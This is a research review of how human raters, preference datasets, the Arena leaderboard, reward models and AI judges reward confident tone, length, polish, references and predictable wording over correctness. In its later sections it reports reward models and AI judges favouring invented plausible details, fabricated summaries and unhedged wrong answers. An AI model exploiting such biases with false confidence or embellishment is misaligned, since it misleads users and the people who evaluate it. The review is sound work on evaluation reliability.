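In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an image, a description of a moral situation, and an AI's verdict on it with a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations contained a planted error, such as a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. The researchers kept the reasons the same but swapped individual words to make the explanation sound hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Each participant saw one explanation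 and answered whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures appear to cover both sound and flawed explanations, because participants flagged 58% of the flawed ones on average. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The effect was largest for missing steps, which participants noticed 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions. This fits attribute substitution, which should increase as checking gets harder.

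Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, which seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result. The results may differ because people usually have their own opinion about a moral question and can judge the verdict by it, whereas most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants didn't know the answers to the questions they were given. On the exam questions, they chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time.

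### When it makes sense to follow tone

How much raters should rely on tone depends on how often hedges accompany wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured this for hedges that models added without prompting. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, so raters have reason to doubt hedged answers more.

A reader can infer much less from the absence of a hedge than from its presence. Models left hedges out of 88.9% of their right answers, but also out of 75.3% of their wrong ones. A cue's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hedging had an AUC of 0.56. A rater who relies on it will do slightly better than chance and will accept most errors.

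*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how people respond to well-placed and badly placed hedges. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) tried to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The AI picked the right piece 36% of the time. The study then had 210 people read the transcripts from the human player's point of view and choose whether to accept each move.

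Participants who read only the AI's original messages accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. They rated how confident the AI sounded at 86 out of 100. Another group, who read the same messages but could also see the board, rated its confidence almost as high (83) but accepted only 30% of wrong moves and 65% of right ones. So when people had another way to judge the move, they could recognize that a message sounded confident without believing it.

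For three other groups, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message. With the description alone, people accepted 57% of wrong moves. One of the groups also saw hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This group accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones. Following tone was sensible here because every hedged move was wrong.

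The last group saw hedges wherever the AI reported high uncertainty, which is closer to what a real system could do. When a hedge appeared on a correct move, people accepted the move only 49% of the time, compared with 87% in the group that read the same descriptions without hedges. They could have checked the description against the original request, but many seem to have relied on the hedge instead. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 13 correct moves.

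These experiments did not test for two signs of substitution in how people respond to tone. Participants were never told that tone carried no information, and those who followed a confident tone were never asked whether they knew it had affected their judgment.

### Reading ease, grammar and polish

Hosking and colleagues' simple and complex answers provide a rough test of whether fluency, or ease of reading, makes claims seem true. Crowdworkers marked slightly more errors in the simple answers, which were written for a child, than in the complex ones (5.1% against 4.4%). A fluency effect should have led them to mark fewer, but the difference wasn't significant. Raters also found the simple answers less assertive, which could have hidden a small benefit from easy reading.

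Grammatical quality and reading ease are different properties, but they overlap. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but imitated a learner of English. GPT-4 wrote each kind at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The raters, who compared the answers in pairs, were 377 crowdworkers, 20 better-educated "experts" and two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

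Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one version beats the other. Reward model scores use the same kind of formula on a different scale. With a gap of 100 Elo points, the higher-rated version should win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
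|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The ratings Wu and Aji collected differ by judge, although their headline finding is that judges prefer answers with factual errors to short or ungrammatical ones. Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors a little above short correct ones. Experts strongly preferred correct answers, even ungrammatical ones. GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated ungrammatical answers below answers with major factual errors, but they rated short correct answers above long ones with major errors.

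An overall preference may show only what judges care about. GPT-4, which had been told to consider the level of detail, sometimes chose a long answer even after pointing out its factual errors. Wu and Aji therefore ran the comparison again with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated correct but ungrammatical answers (1018) far above answers with major factual errors (794). Its low overall rating of ungrammatical answers therefore mostly reflected the weight it gave to language.

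Grammar still affected the accuracy ratings somewhat. Neither the correct answers nor the ungrammatical ones contained factual errors, so their accuracy ratings should have been equal, but the correct answers led by 41 points among crowdworkers, 104 among experts and 182 for GPT-4. This looks like substitution, though the gap could also reflect differences in content, because GPT-4 wrote the two versions separately and they sometimes gave different advice. The experts also judged only 200 comparisons, so each of their ratings rests on a few dozen of them.

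Two recent studies are often relevant to claims about polished AI text, but neither isolates the effect of fluency. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 people rated how factual short academic summaries were. Without any label or other help, they gave fluent fabrications 6.28 out of 10 and true summaries 5.78, a difference well within chance (p = .43). One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed", so at least some people know they are using style. But the true and false summaries were designed to be equally fluent, so the result shows only that people couldn't tell them apart. A reader who ignored style might have done no better. The topics also differed: the true summary in this condition was about quantum computing, and the false ones were about silk and matcha.

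*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happens when AI models pass a text along repeatedly. Readers found the final versions more credible, trustworthy and convincing than the originals. This held for both an originally hedged text and an originally assertive one, which suggests that polish may matter as well as the removal of hedges. However, repeated rewriting can also change content, and the experiment used only two texts.

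### Length and references

Length affects judged correctness more clearly than grammar does. When Wu and Aji's raters judged accuracy separately from other qualities, crowdworkers rated long correct answers 93 Elo points above short correct ones, equivalent to winning 63% of comparisons. Experts rated the long answers 140 points higher, equivalent to winning 69%. Neither version contained factual errors, so a preference for detail shouldn't have affected the accuracy ratings.

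Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect with explanations. People were most confident in an AI's answer when it came with a long explanation, less confident with a short one, and least confident with none. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, while the AUC of the models' internal confidence was around 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question.

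A small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had a similar result, although its 28 participants were predicting GPT-4's answer to a related question. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for either a right or a wrong answer, so the presence of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, although it is reasonable to expect a person who can explain an answer to know more than one who can't. References are also a poor guide when models invent them.

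In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 US adults to rate their trust in AI-written search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. The trust scale included how accurate and believable the answer seemed. Adding reference links increased trust, and by just as much when the links were broken or invented. Coloured highlighting of the AI's level of certainty reduced trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. A developer who followed these ratings would add references of any quality and hide the AI's uncertainty.

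Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) were a little more discerning. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant, and others were random ones from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Perhaps they noticed that some web addresses had nothing to do with their question, whereas an invented link on the right subject looks plausible until someone opens it. Participants checked a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had one.

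### Expertise, time and newer models

Wu and Aji's experts were much better than crowdworkers at penalising false answers. Their ratings imply that a long correct answer would beat one with major factual errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% for crowdworkers. But "expert" meant someone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the questions needed no special knowledge. The result may reflect care or reading skill, and it doesn't show how a doctor would rate medical answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, references increased trust more among people with less education.

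Raters who find errors still seem to be influenced by style. The same experts who penalised false answers also rated long correct answers as more accurate than short ones. Even when asked specifically about accuracy, crowdworkers gave almost the same rating to short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955).

More time might help, but none of these experiments randomly assigned how much time people had. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, which is barely enough time to look anything up. Park and colleagues found similar rates of error detection after excluding the fastest responses. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking claims was almost unrelated to their accuracy (r = 0.099). That correlation doesn't show how a deadline would affect accuracy, because people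 may spend longest on the hardest claims. The study also found that people given AI explanations or retrieved evidence were fairly confident in their wrong judgments.

Most of the answers in these experiments came from models that are now old. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, and even Poelitz and colleagues' 2026 experiment used messages from GPT-4.1. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so raters would rely more on tone. Relying on tone would do less harm if newer models hedged mainly when they were wrong, but *Wrong with Confidence* found only a weak link between hedging and error.

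## What large records of human preferences show

Preference data cover far more answers than the experiments do. In the main analyses, longer answers got higher ratings, answers with hedges won slightly less often, and raters tended to prefer text that a language model can easily predict. It is much harder to tell from these records whether raters mistook these cues for correctness.

Preference records are hard to interpret because nobody deliberately varied the cues. A model may have hedged because the question was hard, for example. *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedged answers are wrong more often, so even raters who looked up every fact would reject them more often. Long answers may likewise win because they contain more useful information. A statistical analysis can hold such differences constant only if someone measured them, and most preference records include no independent check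 of whether each answer was correct.

Many records also come from volunteers who choose their own questions. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website that has collected more than 250,000 votes on pairs of AI answers. They caution that rankings based on these votes depend on who takes part and what they ask. More votes would make the rankings more precise but would not remove this dependence.

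### Length, formatting and refusals

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from AI answers with what they score highly. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected from crowdworkers in late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

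Participants gave factuality an average importance of 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. The survey had no questions about length, formatting or refusals. Chen and colleagues then used a regression to find which features were associated with higher scores among answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table shows the change in score for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

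| Feature of the answer | Change in score (points) | Matching survey item and its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness (89.6) |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing (86.8) |
| Words of caution | +0.05 | Safety (80.5) |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, which is modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Longer answers also scored higher later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, but the weight was only 1.84 points.

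PRISM doesn't record whether the answers were true. As a stand-in for factuality, Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. By that measure, an answer that dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859 is as factual as one that gives the correct year, 1869. The analysis therefore can't show whether participants who said they wanted facts cared more about length than accuracy.

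Chen and colleagues consider several reasons why stated priorities might predict scores poorly. People may not know what drives their judgments. Their preferences may also change with the request. On controversial topics, length affected scores more and refusals lowered them less. The best-supported explanation is measurement mismatch, meaning that the text features failed to capture the qualities people had in mind.

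To test this, they first checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to the matching text feature. On average, the extra weight was 0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. They then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each answer. People who especially valued factuality gave higher scores to models that others found factual, and the average across all the qualities rose to 0.93 points. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different quality.

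So people's stated priorities have some relation to their ratings, and at least part of the apparent gap is due to crude measures. Part of the improvement may have come from averaging, since an average of many opinions is less noisy than a word count from one answer. The opinions also covered only the answers that participants had chosen as best.

Measurement mismatch doesn't rule out attribute substitution, because perceived factuality may depend on length. Participants rated longer answers as more factual (a standardised association of 0.09), while the density of numbers and names had almost no association with these ratings (0.01). Substitution would produce this pattern, but so could honest judgment, because the survey item was "factual and informative" and a longer answer can be more informative without being more accurate.

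People can describe some of their preference for length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The reasons participants gave for particular choices closely followed how factual, helpful or creative they found the answer and had little to do with its length. But the form offered only the seven surveyed qualities as reasons, so participants may have known that length influenced them and had no place to record it.

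### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Length also affects public rankings of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. If voters reward long and heavily formatted answers, a model can rise in the ranking by writing that way.

The group that ran the site introduced a correction called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four terms to the formula:

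P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s is a model's strength, and each z compares the two answers on one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values for that feature by the sum of those values, then puts the result on a common scale. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS fits the formula to the votes to estimate the strengths and the style weights γ together. The strengths then give an estimate of how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting.

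Length had a weight of 0.249, and the other features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. For two equally strong models, an advantage of one unit in length predicts 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The correction changed the August 2024 ranking considerably for some models:

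| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and style control moves a model in the ranking only if its answers differ in length or formatting from those of its rivals. The 2024 changes are therefore a poor guide to how far it moves today's top models. The method is still in use. LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes it, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as style.

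One set of style weights may not suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after finding that style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added two corrections for votes that it collects partway through chats. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The second bias could come from familiarity with a style, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began.

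Style control doesn't separate style from correctness. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Adjusting for length could take away credit that such an answer deserves. The formula also has no term for tone, so it doesn't adjust for votes that a model wins by sounding sure.

### Hedges and words of certainty

The main evidence on tone comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four preference datasets for hedges and for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain", then compared the answers raters chose with those they rejected.

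Words of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the texts raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, while hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 8% less often than texts with words of certainty and 9% less often than plain texts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty.

One of their experiments suggests why adding "I'm certain" doesn't help. They showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as those with openings that expressed certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A plain statement may already sound sure, so adding words of certainty makes little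 difference. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, because the models in that study changed the tone of the whole answer instead of adding a phrase.

The penalty for hedges in the datasets is small. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so the percentages imply that about 47% of hedged texts were chosen, where 50% would mean no penalty. Zhou and colleagues also didn't control for correctness, and a gap of this size could easily arise if hedged answers tended to be worse. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so people may not have made all of the choices.

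Zhou and colleagues found a far larger difference in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on these datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening phrase of an answer. Its average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one would be expected to be preferred more than 99% of the time.

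If the reward model had learned only the average penalty in the data, the gap would have been about 0.12. Perhaps raters disliked hedges more in short factual answers than elsewhere, or the model generalised badly to fragments that never name a city. Either way, its scores do not directly measure what raters wanted, and later controlled tests of reward models give better evidence on hedges.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Versions without RLHF used more hedges than words of certainty, and versions with RLHF did the reverse. The researchers attribute this change to raters' bias against uncertainty. That bias could explain why hedges became rarer, but not why words of certainty became more common, because raters didn't favour them.

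### Familiarity and predictable text

Nobody knows what the raters behind a preference dataset had read, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used a language model's predictions to estimate how familiar a text would be. They propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour conventional text, and write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

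The first term is the answer's real usefulness. In the second, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no RLHF, gives to the answer. The weight α says how much raters reward predictable text beyond its usefulness, and ε is noise. Because the noise depends only on the prompt, it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If the answers are also equally useful, the difference in reward is

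r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = α [log π_ref(y₁ | x) − log π_ref(y₂ | x)].

Any consistent preference between such answers would then reveal α. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful.

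The more predictable answer usually won. The estimate of α, which measures the strength of this preference, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text, and the first estimate means that an answer with half the perplexity of its rival would win about 60% of the time. The result was similar when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

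These estimates use the average log probability per token, but the equation uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. Using 0.57 directly in the equation to predict the effects of training would greatly exaggerate the bias.

Matching on correctness makes this stronger evidence than a raw comparison of winning and losing answers, but the study doesn't test whether familiarity makes raters misjudge correctness. The correctness scores are themselves human ratings, so if familiar wording made an answer seem more correct, matching on those scores would hide the effect. And because the outcome is helpfulness, the preference that remains could be a reasonable taste for conventional writing.

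Answer length is another possible explanation, and the regression does not control for it. The later words of a long text are often easier to predict because more context comes before them, so longer answers could have lower perplexity and also win for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

A second analysis in *Verbalized Sampling* covers more data but controls for fewer factors. Five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Base models tend to assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so some agreement with careful raters is expected. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people.

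It is an assumption that low perplexity measures familiarity to a human reader. The assumption is plausible for phrases that are common both in everyday reading and in training data. But a base model is trained on far more text than any rater has read, including specialist text that most people would find strange. A passage can also be predictable because it repeats itself or restates the question. Using two base models shows that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but both could differ from people in the same way. A direct test would have some people rate how familiar each answer feels and check whether those ratings predict other people's choices.

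Zhang and colleagues also argue that typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving nearly the same answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that preference data can have such a bias no matter how large the dataset is, but reports that mode collapse isn't inevitable. A model's answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

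### Do ratings reflect stable preferences?

All these analyses treat a rating as evidence of something the rater consistently wants or believes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that ratings often are not such evidence. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind.

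Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 20% differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers then classified 44 cases with identical prompts and answers. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They chose these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

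The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

*Rater State Bias* points out that averaging largely cancels out random inconsistency, but not shifts that push many raters in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues report such a pattern in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

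The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

They also accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, reflect stable preferences. In the PRISM analysis, Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between people in how much they rewarded length. If those differences follow a bell curve, their estimates imply that around 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations per person were too few to identify those participants.

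Unstable preferences could make attribute substitution more likely, since a rater with no settled view has more reason to rely on whatever is easy to notice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that ratings are best understood as survey answers, which depend partly on how the interface presents the question. The repeated ratings in PRISM are not themselves evidence of substitution, though, because the text's length, tone and wording don't change between ratings. When one person scores the same text 10 and then 100, something outside the text must explain the difference.

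Consistency checks can also miss substitution. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A rater who always mistakes length or a confident tone for accuracy would also give consistent ratings.

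## Controlled tests of reward models and AI judges

Researchers can change one cue in an answer and measure how a reward model's score changes, and they can repeat this thousands of times at little cost. In a test of five reward models, hedging often lowered a right answer's score below that of a plainly stated wrong answer. An older reward model favoured padded answers, but several newer ones penalise them. The evidence on familiarity is mostly correlational, and only a few results bear on fluency.

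### Changing one cue at a time

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a cue doesn't reliably show whether a reward model favours the cue, because, as with preference records, the two groups may differ in other ways. A counterfactual pair avoids this problem because its two answers differ only in the cue. Such pairs are easy to write for one-line answers. For longer answers, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the text and change only the cue, but it tends to change other things too.

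Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, demonstrate the difficulty with a cue that shouldn't matter, which is whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos into reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. One of the misspelled reviews went through these steps:

1. The original began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model scored it −7.6.
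2. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The new version began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6.
3. GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again. The result began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6.

An opening vowel has no effect on the score, but comparing the original with the first rewrite makes it appear to lower the score by 2.0 points. This is because GPT-4o also corrected the typos, unprompted, when it rewrote the original. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, correctly shows no effect.

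In general, if c is the effect of the cue, t is the effect of the typos and a is everything else, the original scores a + c + t. The first rewrite removes the cue and the typos, so it scores a. The second restores only the cue, so it scores a + c. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives c + t, but subtracting it from the second rewrite's gives c. RATE averages this second difference over many answers. For answers that start without the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so RATE subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's.

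Reber and colleagues prove that RATE works on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the cue, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the cue is present. Rewrites that add or remove hedges could break the first condition. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model told to sound unsure often added reasons for doubt. If a rewriter adds such reasons along with the hedges and deletes them when it removes the hedges, RATE will count their effect as part of the effect of hedging.

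In the vowel experiment, the estimates from the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite became less accurate as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero. They also tested a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Length should have almost no effect on its output. When they made the positive reviews in the sample longer, the estimate from the comparison of averages changed sharply, the single rewrite's changed slightly, and the double rewrite's again held steady.

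### Assertiveness

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a template instead of a rewriter, presenting each answer once as "The answer is..." and once as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". They tested five open reward models on four sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of tasks (BigBench). Three of the models come from the company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, is older and much weaker.

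According to Fein and colleagues, an ideal reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The hedged wrong answer ranks above the direct one because the hedge at least warns the reader. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would give both wrong versions the same score. The table shows how often the hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher than the direct version.

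| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

All five models preferred the direct wrong answer overall, although AllenAI's model favoured the hedged one on PlausibleQA. These percentages can make a small bias look large. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so even a tiny penalty applied to every hedge would produce figures close to zero.

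The size of the penalty is better measured by how often it changes which answer scores higher. When Fein and colleagues hedged the right answer and left the wrong one direct, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell by 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy was already low, and by between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the others. On the mathematics questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

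It is less clear that this is substitution. If tone stood in for correctness, it should matter more when the reward model can't identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues separated the questions where each model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those where it didn't. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the model preferred the direct version of the right answer at least as often on the questions it had ranked correctly as on those it had got wrong. This isn't a clean test, because there is some reason to penalize a hedge less when the model mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. But the results fit a general penalty for hedging at least as well as they fit the use of tone as a fallback on hard questions.

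Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to right answers, a test they adapted from Leng and colleagues. A reward model should favour the high label when it can identify the right answer and a lower one when it can't. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best of the five models and about zero for the OpenAssistant model.

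AI judges also penalise hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests judges on answers containing expressions of certainty or doubt. Judges, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down both kinds of expression, but doubt more heavily. The OpenAssistant reward model showed the same pattern in Zhou and colleagues' test on capital cities.

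An answer can also sound confident by including details it has no basis for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a reward model favoured such answers. Their automated search doesn't require researchers to guess a bias in advance. A language model reads a set of answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model scores higher and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates lower, then tries variations on them. On Skywork Llama 8B with 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which passed a final test on new questions.

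One topic was made-up events that sound plausible. Prompted by a result from the search, Wang and colleagues had models add false but believable details to answers about these events. The details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large predicts that people would choose the embellished answer 93% of the time, but the AI judge chose it 16% of the time.

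The search can't find a bias that the reward model and the AI judge share, because it discards any feature that the judge also favours. If both favour an assertive tone, for example, the search won't report it.

Earlier AI judges were themselves vulnerable to invented content. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified six biases from errors made by judges such as GPT-4 and built 80 test cases. When a user asked for a summary but forgot to include the text, judges tended to prefer an answer that summarised an imaginary text over one that pointed out the omission. They also gave too much credit to wrong answers that contained figures, technical terms or citations. References, even invented ones, had a similar effect on Li and Aral's participants.

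### Length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested early AI judges by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list. The copy added no information, but GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude usually preferred the padded answer to the original, while GPT-4 rarely did. In a later test by Park, Jwa and colleagues, a judge trained on preference data began to lose accuracy when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one.

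To test reward models, Fein and colleagues collected one right and one wrong solution to each school mathematics problem in a set. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then had a language model expand each right solution to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the right solution equally often before and after the expansion.

| Reward model | Chose the right solution at normal length | Chose the right solution when padded |
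|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The OpenAssistant model couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it strongly favoured the right one when it was also longer. This comes closest to attribute substitution of all the results on reward models, because the score followed length, an easy cue, where the model couldn't detect correctness.

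The newer models made the opposite error. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the models' developers, who tried to remove the preference for length from the training data and seem to have overcorrected. But a fairly small language model padded each solution in a single rewrite, so some of the penalty may be for mistakes or clumsy filler it introduced. A double rewrite would help separate the effect of these flaws from the effect of length.

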